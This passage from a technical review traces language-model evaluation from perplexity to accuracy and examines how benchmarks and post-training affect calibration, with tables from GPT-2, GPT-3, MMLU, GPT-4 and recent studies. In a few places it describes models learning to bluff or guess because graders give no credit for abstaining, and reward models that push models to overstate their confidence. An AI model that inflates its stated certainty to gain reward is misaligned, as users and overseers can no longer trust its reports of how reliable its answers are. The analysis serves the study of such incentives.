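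| Omni-MATH | Olympiad mathematics | Equivalence to the reference answer | None |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 2,500 questions from dozens of fields | Multiple choice or equivalence | None |
| IFEval | Following instructions | Automatic checks | None |
| SWE-bench | Software problems from GitHub | Tests of the code | None |
| WildBench | Conversations with real users | Score from 1 to 10 by a language model | Partial |

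Nine of the ten evaluations grade answers as right or wrong and give no credit for abstaining. WildBench, the tenth, may also encourage guessing. Its instructions give 3 or 4 points to a reply that doesn't meaningfully help the user, which would probably include "I don't know", and 5 or 6 to a fair reply that contains factual errors or hallucinations.

Some of the other benchmarks may reward bluffing more than their rules imply. The mathematics benchmarks and Humanity's Last Exam use language models to judge whether an answer matches the reference, and Kalai and colleagues cite evidence that such judges sometimes accept long answers that are wrong. A confident wrong answer would then have a better chance of earning a point than "I don't know", which has none.

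Kalai and colleagues chose the benchmarks for their influence, so nine out of ten is not an estimate for benchmarks in general. HELM alone contains hundreds of evaluations, some of which allow "I don't know", and Humanity's Last Exam reports calibration error as well as accuracy. Choosing influential benchmarks is still reasonable for studying incentives, because developers pay most attention to prominent results. Google and OpenAI featured several of the same benchmarks in their publications. The survey shows how these benchmarks grade abstention, but it does not measure how strongly developers respond to them.

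The lack of credit for "I don't know" also has different effects in different tests. A multiple-choice exam may not offer that option, and likelihood ranking always selects an answer, so the model cannot abstain. The incentive to guess affects the model's behaviour only when the model writes its own reply.

### Guesses from a calibrated model

Rewarding guesses is different from rewarding miscalibration, because a model can answer every question and still be calibrated. Suppose it has no information about a stranger's birthday and gives each of the 365 dates a probability of 1/365. Asked for the date, it answers "1 January". Over many such questions it will be wrong about 364 times in 365, as its probabilities imply, so it is perfectly calibrated. No other strategy would give it higher accuracy on these questions.

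Kalai and colleagues make a similar point about the calibration error measure in Humanity's Last Exam. A model that gives only false answers has a calibration error of zero if it states 0% confidence in each, while a model that gives only correct answers with the same stated confidence has the worst possible calibration error.

For a base model, calibration can even lead to wrong answers. Kalai and colleagues study facts with no pattern that a model could learn, such as birthdays, and assume that the training text contains no errors. They prove that, apart from some correction terms, the rate of false answers is at least

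(share of training facts that appear exactly once) − δ

where δ is the measure of miscalibration from their argument about rescaling the probabilities of texts. If 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear only once, a well-calibrated base model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. The reason is that facts seen only once indicate how many others the model has never seen. Text of this kind usually gives a date after "was born on", so a calibrated model produces a date there even if it doesn't know the right one.

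A model that abstained could avoid these errors, but its probabilities would no longer match the text it learned from, so δ would be large and the model would lose calibration to text. Its verbalised confidence could still be well calibrated, for instance if it declined to give a date and, when pressed, offered one with a stated chance of 1 in 365.

Right-or-wrong grading does not reward a model for indicating how uncertain its answer is. A grader who checks only the date gives "1 January, but that is a pure guess" the same mark as "1 January".

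## How evaluation moved from perplexity to accuracy

Early language models were components of speech recognisers, where they supplied the probability of each sentence a speaker might have said. Separate systems handled translation, question answering and summarisation, each with its own scores that compared the output with a human reference. Perplexity lost its central place once language models could do these tasks, because scores for them already existed.

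### A measure of difficulty

In 1977, Jelinek, Mercer, Bahl and Baker introduced perplexity in *Perplexity—a measure of the difficulty of speech recognition tasks*, using it to measure tasks rather than models. They used counterexamples to show that two existing, cruder measures were inadequate: vocabulary size and branching factor, which is the number of words that a task's grammar allows at each point.

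It is easy to construct one. Suppose a grammar always allows ten words. If they are equally likely, the perplexity is 10. If one of them comes up 91% of the time and the other nine 1% each, the branching factor is still ten, but the perplexity is only about 1.65, and the recogniser has a much easier job. The speech tasks of the time show the same discrepancy:

| Task | Vocabulary | Branching factor (dynamic) | Perplexity per word |
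|---|---|---|---|
| IBM-Lasers | 1,000 | 1,000 | 21.11 |
| IBM-Raleigh | 250 | 7.32 | 7.74 |
| CMU-AIX05 | 1,011 | 35 | 6.41 |

The CMU task had the lowest perplexity, despite having the largest vocabulary and a branching factor nearly five times that of the IBM-Raleigh task. For grammars that came without probabilities, Jelinek and colleagues used the probabilities with the highest entropy, in effect assuming that speakers are as unpredictable as the grammar permits. They acknowledged that perplexity also had weaknesses.

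The same calculation can rank models if they are all tested on the same text. In *An Estimate of an Upper Bound for the Entropy of English* (1992), Brown, Della Pietra and colleagues suggested the Brown Corpus, a balanced sample of printed English, as a standard for measuring progress this way. Their model predicted each word from the two before it and had a cross-entropy of 1.75 bits per character, or a perplexity of about 247 per word. They hoped better models would steadily lower the cross-entropy, which is also an upper bound on the true entropy of English. Accuracy on the same corpus would have looked quite different, because guessing "the" every time would be right about 7% of the time, far more often than one time in 247.

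### Perplexity and word errors

Speech researchers also used the word error rate, which is the number of wrong, missing and added words in the recogniser's transcript divided by the number of words in the correct transcript. Users notice these errors, whereas perplexity is useful to them only if it predicts the errors. But researchers could compute perplexity quickly, without running a recogniser.

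By the late 1990s, speech recognition researchers knew that perplexity was an unreliable predictor of word error rate. In *Evaluation Metrics for Language Models* (1998), Chen, Beeferman and Rosenfeld compared the two measures across more than thirty models they had built. Perplexity tracked word error rate very well among n-gram models, which predict each word from the few words before it, provided that the training text resembled the speech. It did much worse when they included other kinds of model. *A New Metric for Stochastic Language Model Evaluation* (Ito, Kohda and Ostendorf, 1999) also described a good correlation for simple n-grams and a poor one for more complicated models.

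One reason for the mismatch is that a recogniser outputs only its best candidate. Suppose the speaker said "flour", and the sound fits "flour" and "flower" equally well. One language model gives "flour" a probability of 0.02 and "flower" 0.002, while another gives them 0.2 and 0.02. The second model's log loss on this word is 2.3 nats lower, but both models lead to the correct transcript. A third model gives "flour" 0.010 and "flower" 0.011, so the transcript is wrong. Swapping those two probabilities would correct it but lower the loss by less than 0.1 nats.

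Ito and colleagues proposed a measure based on the difference between the model's score for the word in the text and its score for the word it ranked highest. This difference is zero whenever the right word comes first, whether the model gave it a probability of 0.2 or 0.99. The measure is flawed if used alone, because a model that gave every word the same probability would also have a difference of zero. The proposal shows that two decades before chatbots, some researchers wanted to replace perplexity with something closer to accuracy so that they could better predict errors in the final output.

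### GPT-2 and its mixed table

GPT-2, which OpenAI announced in February 2019, brought the two traditions together. OpenAI had trained it only to predict the next word of web pages, then tried it on a range of tests without training it on any of them. OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* (2019) lists ten results on which the model set a record. Four are accuracies, four are perplexities and two are in bits per character. Here are six of them:

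| Measure | Test | Previous record | GPT-2 | People |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | LAMBADA | 59.23% | 63.24% | over 95% |
| Accuracy | Winograd Schema Challenge | 63.7% | 70.70% | over 92% |
| Perplexity | LAMBADA | 99 | 8.6 | about 1–2 |
| Perplexity | WikiText-103 | 18.3 | 17.48 | unknown |
| Perplexity | Penn Treebank | 46.54 | 35.76 | unknown |
| Bits per character | enwik8 | 0.99 | 0.93 | unknown |

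The last column suggests one attraction of accuracy, which is that it makes models easier to compare with people. OpenAI could give a human figure for all four accuracies, but the entry is "unknown" for five of the six results based on probabilities. People can pick an answer, but they can't readily state a probability for every word that might come next. The accuracies show that GPT-2 was within three percentage points of people on two tests built from children's books and about 30 points behind them on LAMBADA. Its perplexity of 17.48 on Wikipedia articles has no human figure to compare it with.

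LAMBADA, which tests prediction of the last word of a passage, appears twice in the table, and the progress looks much larger in perplexity than in accuracy. Perplexity fell by a factor of more than 11, or about 2.4 nats per missing word, while accuracy rose by four points. The comparison is rough because the two previous records may belong to different systems, but accuracy often hides gradual progress of this kind.

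### What GPT-3 left out

A year later, Brown, Mann and colleagues (2020) introduced GPT-3 in *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*. The model had more than 100 times as many parameters as GPT-2. Under the heading of language modelling, they reported only one perplexity, 20.50 on the Penn Treebank, where the previous best was 35.8.

*Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* omitted the four tests taken from Wikipedia because GPT-3's training data contained all of their text, and the One Billion Word benchmark because the data contained a large part of it. Wikipedia made up only 3% of what GPT-3 trained on, but training went through it 3.4 times on average, more often than any other source. A low perplexity on those articles could have reflected memorization instead of prediction. The Penn Treebank didn't have this problem because its text predates the modern internet.

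Overlap with the training data was also a problem for the accuracy tests. The team had tried to remove all test material from the training data, but a bug left some of it in, and retraining the model would have cost too much. Instead, they analysed the effect on each test, concluded that it was minimal for most, and either marked the doubtful results or left them out. They found a significant minority of LAMBADA in the training data but judged the effect negligible. Most of the accuracy tests therefore passed the check that ruled out five perplexity tests, probably because a perplexity test consists of ordinary published text, which a web-sized training set is likely to contain in full.

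A second reason is that Brown and colleagues wanted to show that a model could learn a task from a few solved examples in the prompt. Running text such as the Penn Treebank does not divide into examples, so they could test the model on it only without them. The summary graph near the beginning of the paper averages accuracy across 42 benchmarks, although Brown and colleagues warn readers not to treat the average as a rigorous benchmark.

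LAMBADA again has both measures, and the results show how a test's format can distort a perplexity:

| Setting | Accuracy | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| Previous best | 68.0% | 8.63 |
| GPT-3, no examples | 76.2% | 3.00 |
| GPT-3, one example | 72.5% | 3.35 |
| GPT-3, several examples | 86.4% | 1.92 |

The missing word in LAMBADA always ends a sentence, but a prompt without examples doesn't indicate this. A model therefore also gives probability to words that would continue the sentence, which are reasonable predictions but count as wrong. From several fill-in-the-blank examples, GPT-3 could infer that the answer was exactly one final word, so part of the fall in its perplexity from 3.00 to 1.92 comes from the clearer format. The same ambiguity lowers accuracy, so neither measure isolates how well a model uses the passage.

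The GPT-3 team still tracked perplexity through its logarithm, cross-entropy. They trained eight models of different sizes and plotted each model's cross-entropy on held-out text against the computing power used to train it. The loss kept falling along nearly the same smooth curve that earlier researchers had found for smaller models. Brown and colleagues acknowledged that these gains might come only from modelling spurious details of the training text, and used consistent improvements on the other tasks to argue that the lower loss mattered.

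Researchers outside OpenAI could still measure GPT-3's perplexity. *The Pile* (2021) introduced a large collection of text from many sources. It gives perplexities on each part of the collection for all available versions of GPT-2 and for the four GPT-3 models that OpenAI offered through its API, which lets other people's programs use a model. Larger models generally had lower perplexity, with no sign of diminishing returns. Neither GPT-2 nor GPT-3 was trained on this collection, though their training data may have included some of the same text from elsewhere on the web.

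### Why MMLU used multiple choice

MMLU, a test of four-option questions in 57 subjects, did as much as any other benchmark to make accuracy the usual headline figure. Some researchers had proposed that evaluation should concentrate on text that models generate. In *Measuring Massive Multitask Language Understanding*, Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues (2020) write that generated text is "notoriously difficult to evaluate and lacks a standard metric", so they built a simple test of classification accuracy instead. They presented multiple choice as an alternative to grading free text, not as a replacement for perplexity.

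Hendrycks and colleagues also wanted a test that models would not quickly master. Models had reached superhuman scores on GLUE, a collection of language tasks from 2018, within a year, and had nearly matched people on its harder successor about a year after that. MMLU left more room for improvement, since the largest GPT-3 model scored 43.9%, where random guessing would score 25%. As with GPT-2, accuracy allowed a comparison with people. Untrained people recruited online scored 34.5%, and Hendrycks and colleagues estimated, partly by educated guesswork, that experts would score about 90%.

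MMLU's creators did measure calibration. They wrote that one should not trust a model's prediction unless the model is calibrated, and they compared GPT-3's average confidence with its accuracy in each subject:

| | No examples in the prompt | Five examples |
|---|---|---|
| Largest gap between confidence and accuracy in a subject | 24 points | 14 points |
| Correlation of confidence with accuracy across subjects | 0.63 | 0.81 |

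"Measuring Massive Multitask Language Understanding" concluded that GPT-3 was uncalibrated. It reported a root-mean-square calibration error of 19.4% on elementary mathematics when the prompt contained no examples. This measure resembles the expected calibration error (ECE), but it squares the gaps between confidence and accuracy before averaging them and then takes the square root, so large gaps count for more.

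Comparing by subject is a coarse test, because overconfidence on some questions can cancel underconfidence on others in the same subject. Some subjects also have only 100 questions, so their measured accuracy can easily be 10 points too high or too low by chance. The largest gap with examples, 14 points, is therefore much weaker evidence of miscalibration than the 24-point gap without them. Kadavath and colleagues' more favourable results for lettered questions came two years later, from other models.

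Accuracy does not measure how confident a model was in a wrong answer. Asked how many chromosomes all human somatic cells contain, GPT-3 chose 23 with 97.5% confidence. The correct answer is 46, in 23 pairs. At most 2.5% of the probability was left for the correct option, so the log score would give a penalty of at least 3.7 nats. Accuracy counts the answer as one error, the same as a low-confidence wrong guess among four options.

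Hendrycks and colleagues also used the log probability of the questions to check whether memorisation had inflated GPT-3's accuracy scores. If GPT-3 had memorised the test questions, it should have assigned them unusually high probability and answered them well. Across subjects, the correlation between the log probability of the question and the accuracy of the answer was −0.43 without examples and −0.56 with them. They took this as a sign that the model had not memorised the exact questions.

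### Calibration in BIG Bench, HELM and the leaderboards

Two large projects in 2022 gave calibration more attention. BIG Bench, the collection on which Kadavath and colleagues tested their models, scored both calibration and accuracy on multiple-choice tasks. It found that both improved as models grew but were still poor in absolute terms. Stanford's HELM made calibration one of seven measures, together with accuracy, robustness, fairness, bias, toxicity and efficiency, and applied as many of them as possible to each of 16 core tests.

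HELM's results showed that it was useful to measure calibration separately, because it could not be inferred from a model's place in the accuracy ranking. On HellaSwag, where the model picks the best ending for a short description, more accurate models tended to be worse calibrated, but on OpenBookQA, a set of school science questions, they tended to be better calibrated.

Later leaderboards showed fewer measures. Hugging Face's Open LLM Leaderboard, which opened in 2023, showed scores on a few benchmarks and their average, but no calibration column. Stanford's HELM Lite, released in December 2023, also omitted calibration. Stanford described it as a lightweight evaluation of broad capabilities, which explains the shorter list of measures and does not imply that Stanford considered calibration unimportant. Calibration has not disappeared completely from evaluation, and results for Humanity's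 Last Exam still include calibration error.

### Why perplexity suits chat models badly

Evaluators who wanted to keep perplexity would still have had trouble applying it to chat models. One difficulty, which predates chat models, is that perplexities are hard to compare between models with different tokenisers. Companies can report accuracy whatever tokenisers their models use, and readers can understand what it means. Accuracies are not always easy to compare either, since LLaMA 65B's MMLU score depended heavily on the evaluation program. The Gradient's *Evaluation Metrics for Language Modeling* therefore draws too sharp a contrast with perplexity when it says that 90% accuracy is certainly better than 60% on the same test. Bits per byte removes much of the tokeniser problem, but not the problems that follow.

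#### No single correct reply

Perplexity measures how well a model predicts a given text, but a user's question has many good replies and the reference is only one of them. Suppose the reference answer to "What is the capital of Australia?" is the single word "Canberra". A chat model that tends to answer in complete sentences might give that word a probability of 0.02 as the start of its reply and give "The" nearly all the rest. Its loss on the reference is 3.9 nats, although it would name the right city almost every time. The score mostly measures how closely the model's style matches the reference's.

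Nakkiran and colleagues grouped short factual answers by meaning, but there is no comparable solution for a letter of condolence or a travel plan. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense regard such open-ended tasks as the real gap in the methods, because without a single target answer there is no sequence whose probability can be measured, and both confidence and correctness become hard to define.

#### Training away from web text

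Measuring a chat model's perplexity on ordinary web pages avoids the choice of a reference reply, but that perplexity can rise because post-training deliberately changes what the model predicts. After a question on a web forum, the next line might be "Thanks in advance", a second question or an insult. A base model should give each of these a realistic probability, while a chat model should answer the question. If training lowers the probability of "Thanks in advance" from 0.05 to 0.0005, the loss rises by 4.6 nats whenever a real forum post continues that way, even though the change helps users. Cao and colleagues' finding that instruction training raised the log loss on human text is therefore not, by itself, evidence that the training went wrong.

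Perplexity on web text would still detect a loss of calibration to text. But it can't show whether the model's confidence in its answers has become less reliable, because it also reflects the intended change in behaviour.

#### Hidden reasoning

Many recent models write out a long chain of reasoning, often hidden from the user, before they give an answer. The probability of the answer is then a sum over every chain the model might have written:

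p(answer | question) = Σ p(reasoning | question) × p(answer | question, reasoning)

There are far too many chains to add up. The evaluator can sample some, but must average the right answer's probability across them before taking the logarithm. Suppose half of a model's chains lead it to the right answer and half to a wrong one, so that it gives the right answer a probability of 0.99 after a good chain and 0.01 after a bad one. The average probability is 0.5, so the log loss is 0.69 nats. Computing the loss for each chain and then averaging would give 2.31 nats, more than three times as much.

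The token probabilities in any single reply are also misleading here. They are close to 1 because the model has already reached its answer during its reasoning, so a user who saw them would conclude that it was almost certain. Its real uncertainty appears only in how much its answers vary when it answers the same question several times.

#### Interfaces that return only text

*The Pile* and MMLU both depended on the token probabilities that OpenAI's API returned for GPT-3. MMLU used the probabilities of the four answer letters, while perplexity requires the probability of every token in a text that the evaluator supplies. When OpenAI opened the model behind ChatGPT to developers in March 2023, the API returned only the generated text. In December 2023, OpenAI added log probabilities for the tokens that the model generates. Researchers can use these to study the model's confidence in a one-letter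 answer, but not to compute its perplexity on a book or a news article, because the API does not score text that the evaluator supplies.

Outside evaluators who wanted to compare commercial chat models with open ones therefore needed a score based only on the output, such as accuracy on generated answers. Developers did not face this restriction, since they can always obtain the probabilities of their own models.

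#### Which obstacles also affect calibration

Most of these obstacles apply to perplexity but not to calibration in general. An evaluator can ask a chat model for an answer with a stated probability, or ask the same question many times, regardless of the model's tokeniser or how it reasons. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense stress that the standard calibration measures need only a confidence for each question and a judgement of whether the answer was right. Benchmarks for multiple choice, short answers, mathematics and programming already supply that judgement.

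They conclude that developers could report calibration immediately. That is a little optimistic, because developers first need a way to measure the model's confidence. As they note, stated confidence is sensitive to the wording of the prompt and has no standard format across benchmarks, and even for multiple choice the evaluator must decide which tokens represent the answer. Two developers who made different choices could publish calibration errors that were not comparable. However, developers published MMLU accuracies in 2023 despite the same problem.

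Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense blame convention more than difficulty for how rarely papers report confidence scores. Their best example is translation, where researchers have long built systems that estimate a translation's quality without a reference. Such an estimate can serve as a confidence score, but papers on new translation models rarely report it alongside BLEU, the usual measure of overlap with a human translation.

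### Nine recent model reports

In their review of September 2026, Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense looked for calibration results in the public technical reports and model cards of nine models:

| Developer | Models |
|---|---|
| OpenAI | GPT-5.5, GPT-OSS |
| Google | Gemini 3.5 Flash, Gemma 3 |
| Anthropic | Claude Sonnet 4.6 |
| DeepSeek | DeepSeek V3.2 |
| Meta | Llama 3 |
| Alibaba | Qwen3 |
| Allen Institute for AI | OLMo 3 |

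Every report contained results on dozens of capability and safety benchmarks, but none contained a calibration result. The developers had full access to their models, so a lack of token probabilities cannot explain the omission. Outsiders could also have computed these probabilities for six of the nine models (GPT-OSS, Gemma 3, DeepSeek V3.2, Llama 3, Qwen3 and OLMo 3), which anyone can download and run.

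Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense present the review as an illustration, not a complete survey. They say they may have missed isolated cases but consider the pattern consistent across widely used models. The nine reports come from seven developers, who probably follow similar habits from one release to the next, so the reports are not nine independent observations. Even in a random sample of nine reports, finding no calibration results would be compatible, at 95% confidence, with up to about 28% of all reports having one.

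The review is also limited by its date. It used the reports on GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash available on 23 May 2026, and OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have released newer models since. Public reports also include only what developers chose to publish, and some of these companies may measure calibration internally. Some publish related figures, such as separate counts of wrong answers and abstentions for OpenAI's models on SimpleQA. Those counts show how often a model guesses, but not whether its confidence in a guess is justified.

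Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense name one exception, an earlier report on GPT-4 in which OpenAI documented how reinforcement learning from human feedback affected the model's calibration. OpenAI did not repeat this analysis in its reports on GPT-5.5 and GPT-OSS.

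## What happened to calibration in chat models

OpenAI's March 2023 report on GPT-4 contains the best-known evidence that post-training harms calibration. OpenAI gave the model four-option MMLU questions before and after post-training and recorded the probability it assigned to each answer letter. The resulting plots show an expected calibration error of 0.007 for the base model and 0.074 for the chat model. Kalai and colleagues, who reprinted the plots in 2025, attribute the difference to reinforcement learning.

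The chat model's overconfidence in the answers it chose may have been greater than its calibration error of 0.074, because the plots cover all four answer letters. If a model gives its top letter a probability of 0.97 and that letter is right 85% of the time, the gap is 0.12. The other three letters share the remaining 0.03 and are right 15% of the time in total, so their gaps average 0.04. The average over all four letters is then 0.06, half the gap for the top letter. If OpenAI calculated the error this way, 0.074 would correspond to a gap of about 0.15 for the chosen letters.

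The plots compare one model at two points, and the training between them normally includes supervised fine-tuning as well as reinforcement learning, so they cannot show which stage worsened calibration. They also cover only the probability of a single letter in one exam, and GPT-4's free answers and verbalised confidence could have been better or worse calibrated. Nor do the plots show whether the chat model's confidence no longer distinguished doubtful answers from others or was simply too high for all of them.

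### Repairing calibration with one temperature

Exaggerated confidence is much easier to correct. In 2022, Kadavath and colleagues ran what they call a quick experiment on an assistant they had trained from their base models by reinforcement learning from human feedback. Its token probabilities looked very badly calibrated on three evaluations, but setting the temperature to 2.5 for all three largely fixed the problem.

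The repair works on logits, the raw scores that a network computes for each token before converting them to probabilities. With a temperature T, the probability of token i is

pᵢ = exp(zᵢ/T) / Σ exp(zⱼ/T)

where zᵢ is the token's logit. The difference between two logits is the logarithm of the odds between the two tokens. Suppose post-training multiplies all the logits by 2.5. The log-odds between any two options also become 2.5 times as large, so the likeliest option gains probability at the expense of the others. Dividing the logits by 2.5 undoes this exactly:

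| Option | Base model | After multiplying logits by 2.5 | After dividing by 2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.60 | 0.911 | 0.60 |
| B | 0.20 | 0.058 | 0.20 |
| C | 0.15 | 0.028 | 0.15 |
| D | 0.05 | 0.002 | 0.05 |

A single temperature can't restore calibration if post-training raises a model's confidence more in some subjects than in others. Suppose a base model's answers given with 0.7 confidence are right 70% of the time in both medicine and sport. Post-training then multiplies its log-odds by 1.5 in medicine and by 4 in sport, which raises its confidence in those answers to 0.78 and 0.97. Dividing the log-odds by a temperature of 2.5 lowers these to 0.62 and 0.80, leaving the model underconfident about medicine and overconfident about sport.

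Temperature also cannot restore differences in confidence that training has removed. Suppose a base model correctly assigns 0.6 confidence to its answers on hard questions and 0.9 on easy ones, while the chat model assigns 0.99 to all of them. A temperature of about 4.2 lowers every confidence to 0.75. The chat model is then calibrated if the two kinds of question are equally common, but users can no longer tell from its confidence which answers to check. Temperature also never changes the order of the options, so it cannot correct a model that has learned to rank the wrong one first.

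The same temperature worked for three evaluations, which suggests that the training had sharpened the probabilities fairly evenly. Kadavath and colleagues mention a similar result from earlier work on gender bias, where assistants of this kind scored much like a base model run at a lower temperature. They warn that more intensive reinforcement learning might distort calibration in ways that adjusting the temperature cannot fix. Developers have used reinforcement learning much more heavily since then, so the adjustment that worked in 2022 may not work for current models.

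### Why maximising reward sharpens probabilities

Reinforcement learning makes rewarded responses more likely. Take questions with two possible answers, where the first earns the reward in 70% of cases and the second in 30%, and the model cannot tell the cases apart. If the model gives the first answer with probability p, its expected reward is

0.7p + 0.3(1 − p)

This is the linear score again, and it is highest when p is 1.

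The objective here differs from cross-entropy training in how it responds when the model slightly raises the log-odds of the first answer. The slope of the expected log score is 0.7 − p, while the slope of the expected reward is 0.4 × p(1 − p).

| Probability of the first answer | Slope of the log score | Slope of the reward |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | +0.20 | +0.100 |
| 0.70 | 0 | +0.084 |
| 0.90 | −0.20 | +0.036 |
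| 0.99 | −0.29 | +0.004 |

If an answer is correct in 70% of training examples, cross-entropy training moves the model's probability for that answer toward 0.7 and lowers it if it goes higher. Training on reward keeps raising the probability, though more weakly as the model approaches certainty. *Know When You're Wrong* makes essentially this argument about PPO (proximal policy optimisation) and GRPO (group relative policy optimisation), the most widely used reinforcement-learning algorithms for language models. Both limit how far one update can move the model, but many small updates in the same direction can still take it close to certainty.

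Developers often add a penalty for departing from the starting model. The model then maximises

Σ pᵢ rᵢ − β Σ pᵢ ln(pᵢ/bᵢ)

where rᵢ is the average reward for answer i, bᵢ is the starting model's probability for it, and β is the weight of the penalty. At the maximum, moving a little probability from one answer to another must bring no gain, so rᵢ − β ln(pᵢ/bᵢ) has to be the same for every answer. It follows that

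pᵢ is proportional to bᵢ × exp(rᵢ/β)

The penalty prevents the model from becoming completely certain, but it doesn't keep it calibrated. If the starting model correctly gives the first answer a probability of 0.7, the trained model gives it 0.78 when β is 1, 0.89 when β is 1/3 and 0.992 when β is 0.1. Only an infinitely heavy penalty would hold the probability at 0.7, and then the model could not learn from the reward.

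The formula also offers a possible reason why one temperature can work so well. These are the results for a calibrated starting model, two possible answers, a reward for the correct one and a β of 1/3:

| Starting probability | After training | After a temperature of 2.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 0.73 | 0.60 |
| 0.70 | 0.89 | 0.69 |
| 0.90 | 0.99 | 0.86 |

Adjusting the temperature almost perfectly restores calibration for the less certain answers but leaves the most certain ones slightly underconfident. This is only an illustration, because Kadavath and colleagues' assistant was rewarded for being helpful and harmless, not specifically for being correct.

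Direct preference optimisation (DPO) has no explicit reward, but it can sharpen probabilities just as much. It uses a logarithmic loss, which is a proper score, but the loss applies to the probability that people prefer one reply to another. For a pair of replies A and B, DPO calculates this probability from how far the model has moved from its starting point:

P(A preferred to B) = σ(β × [ln(p_A/b_A) − ln(p_B/b_B)])

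Here σ is the S-shaped function that turns log-odds into a probability. Suppose 70% of people prefer A, the starting model gives A and B equal probability, and β is 0.1. To predict the 70% correctly, the model must multiply the odds of A against B by (7/3)¹⁰, or about 4,800. It then produces A about 4,800 times as often as B, so it is calibrated about people's preferences but almost certain about what to write. If each pair has only one judgement, the recorded preference is always 100% for one reply, so the loss keeps falling however large the odds of that reply become.

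### Confidence that models state in their answers

None of this directly determines how sure a model says it is when asked. In *Just Ask for Calibration*, Tian, Mitchell and colleagues (2023) compared the confidence that models stated with the agreement among ten sampled answers. They used samples because many of the chat models they wanted to test did not provide token probabilities. A language model judged whether differently worded answers were equivalent. They used 1,000 questions from TriviaQA, 1,000 from SciQ (science exam questions) and all 817 from TruthfulQA.

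In the simplest version, the model gave an answer together with the probability that it was correct. In another, it listed four guesses with a probability for each, and the likeliest guess counted. Tian and colleagues took this idea from psychology, where people become less overconfident when they consider alternatives. These are the calibration errors:

| Model | TriviaQA: agreement | One guess | Four guesses | SciQ: agreement | One guess | Four guesses |
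|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT (GPT-3.5) | 0.140 | 0.068 | 0.054 | 0.256 | 0.234 | 0.065 |
| GPT-4 | 0.078 | 0.024 | 0.041 | 0.219 | 0.201 | 0.056 |
| Claude 1 | 0.074 | 0.049 | 0.075 | 0.216 | 0.265 | 0.151 |
| Claude 2 | 0.089 | 0.072 | 0.072 | 0.181 | 0.204 | 0.048 |
| Llama 2 70B Chat | 0.151 | 0.071 | 0.069 | 0.266 | 0.196 | 0.105 |

On TruthfulQA, the errors were 0.405 to 0.451 for agreement and 0.198 to 0.372 for stated probabilities on four guesses, so stated confidence was better but still poor. Across all three datasets, the stated probability for a single guess had a lower error than agreement in 12 of 15 comparisons, and stated probabilities for four guesses had a lower error in 14. Writing out reasoning before stating a confidence did not help. Phrases such as "almost certain" worked about as well as numbers if the researchers first measured how often the model was right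 when it used each phrase.

The comparison is somewhat biased against agreement among samples. Ten samples give only a coarse estimate, although doubling the number for ChatGPT made little difference. For the two Claude models, Tian and colleagues kept the default sampling setting, which draws only from the most likely tokens that together make up 70% of the probability. A token with a probability of 70% or more is then chosen every time, which would make even a perfectly calibrated model look overconfident. Tian and colleagues also describe their calibration error as an average of squared gaps, so these numbers are not directly comparable with those from other papers.

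Better calibration did not always make stated confidence more useful for deciding which answers to trust. Tian and colleagues also discarded the least confident answers and measured the accuracy of the rest, averaged over different cut-offs. On TriviaQA, Claude 1's average was 0.915 when confidence was measured by agreement, but 0.839 when the model gave one guess and stated its confidence. Llama 2's average fell from 0.865 to 0.793, and GPT-4's hardly changed.

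Tian and colleagues did not compare stated confidence before and after reinforcement learning, so their result does not support the conclusion sometimes drawn from it, that chat models keep their calibration and merely express it differently. *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs* (2024) did make that comparison, and it reports that models overstated their confidence more after the training. It attributes this to reward models that gave higher scores to replies with high stated confidence, whatever the quality of the reply. If so, a model can increase its reward by writing "95% sure" instead of "60% sure", even if its answers and token probabilities stay the same.

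### Fine-tuning, preferences and checkable answers

More recent research has tried to identify which stage of post-training worsens calibration. *Restoring Calibration for Aligned Large Language Models* (2025) followed an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 model through pre-training, supervised fine-tuning and DPO, and found significant overconfidence after DPO. This agrees with Nakkiran and colleagues' comparison of three Mistral versions, although that comparison measured confidence by agreement among free-form answers.

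*The Alignment Paradox* (2026) also examines a further training stage, reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), in which a program checks the model's answers, for instance to mathematics problems, and rewards correct ones. It reports that the probabilities of open Mistral and Llama models became sharper at every stage, and that DPO and RLVR increased the number of confident errors by up to 13.7 times.

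The factor of 13.7 is less informative than it looks because a count of confident errors depends on a cut-off. If a model's confidence in each of 100 wrong answers rises from 0.85 to 0.95, the count above a cut-off of 0.9 goes from zero to 100, although confidence has risen by only 0.1. *The Alignment Paradox* also measures the sharpness of the first token's probabilities, which keeps chat models' longer replies from distorting the result. But a chat model could assign a higher probability to starting its reply with "The" without becoming more confident in its answer.

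Program-checked rewards depend on whether an answer is correct, so unlike human preferences, they don't favour answers that merely sound good. This doesn't ensure good calibration, because a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one still has the linear form, which favours certainty in whichever answer is most often correct.

Written reasoning creates a further obstacle. *Balancing Classification and Calibration Performance in Decision-Making LLMs* (2026) considers whether reinforcement learning could improve calibration by rewarding reasoning that ends in an appropriately uncertain decision. This can work only if the model sometimes produces such reasoning. In samples from three Qwen3 models, with 1.7, 4 and 8 billion parameters, the probability of the final decision was already high, so ordinary RLVR had no better-calibrated reasoning to reinforce. The paper found that GRPO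 improved accuracy more than supervised fine-tuning did but left the models overconfident. Supervised fine-tuning led to much better calibration, even on unfamiliar data.

A reasoning model's overall uncertainty appears in how much its answers vary between attempts, not in the probability of the final decision. *Balancing Classification and Calibration Performance in Decision-Making LLMs* explains why the probability of the final token stays too high, but reinforcement learning could still improve or damage the agreement among answers.

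### A controlled comparison

*Know When You're Wrong*, from March 2026, compares the three methods most directly. It trained copies of one chat model, Qwen3-4B-Instruct, on identical data for 1,600 steps each, using supervised fine-tuning, GRPO or DPO. On four tasks with fixed answers, the confidence was the probability of the chosen label divided by the total for all the labels. On three tasks with free answers, the model was asked whether its answer was correct, and the confidence was the probability of "Yes" divided by the total for "Yes" and "No". The results are averages over the seven tasks:

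| Training | Accuracy | ECE | Separation of right from wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original chat model | 78.2% | 0.163 | 0.806 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 82.0% | 0.034 | 0.879 |
| GRPO | 80.6% | 0.135 | 0.809 |
| DPO | 81.3% | 0.117 | 0.785 |

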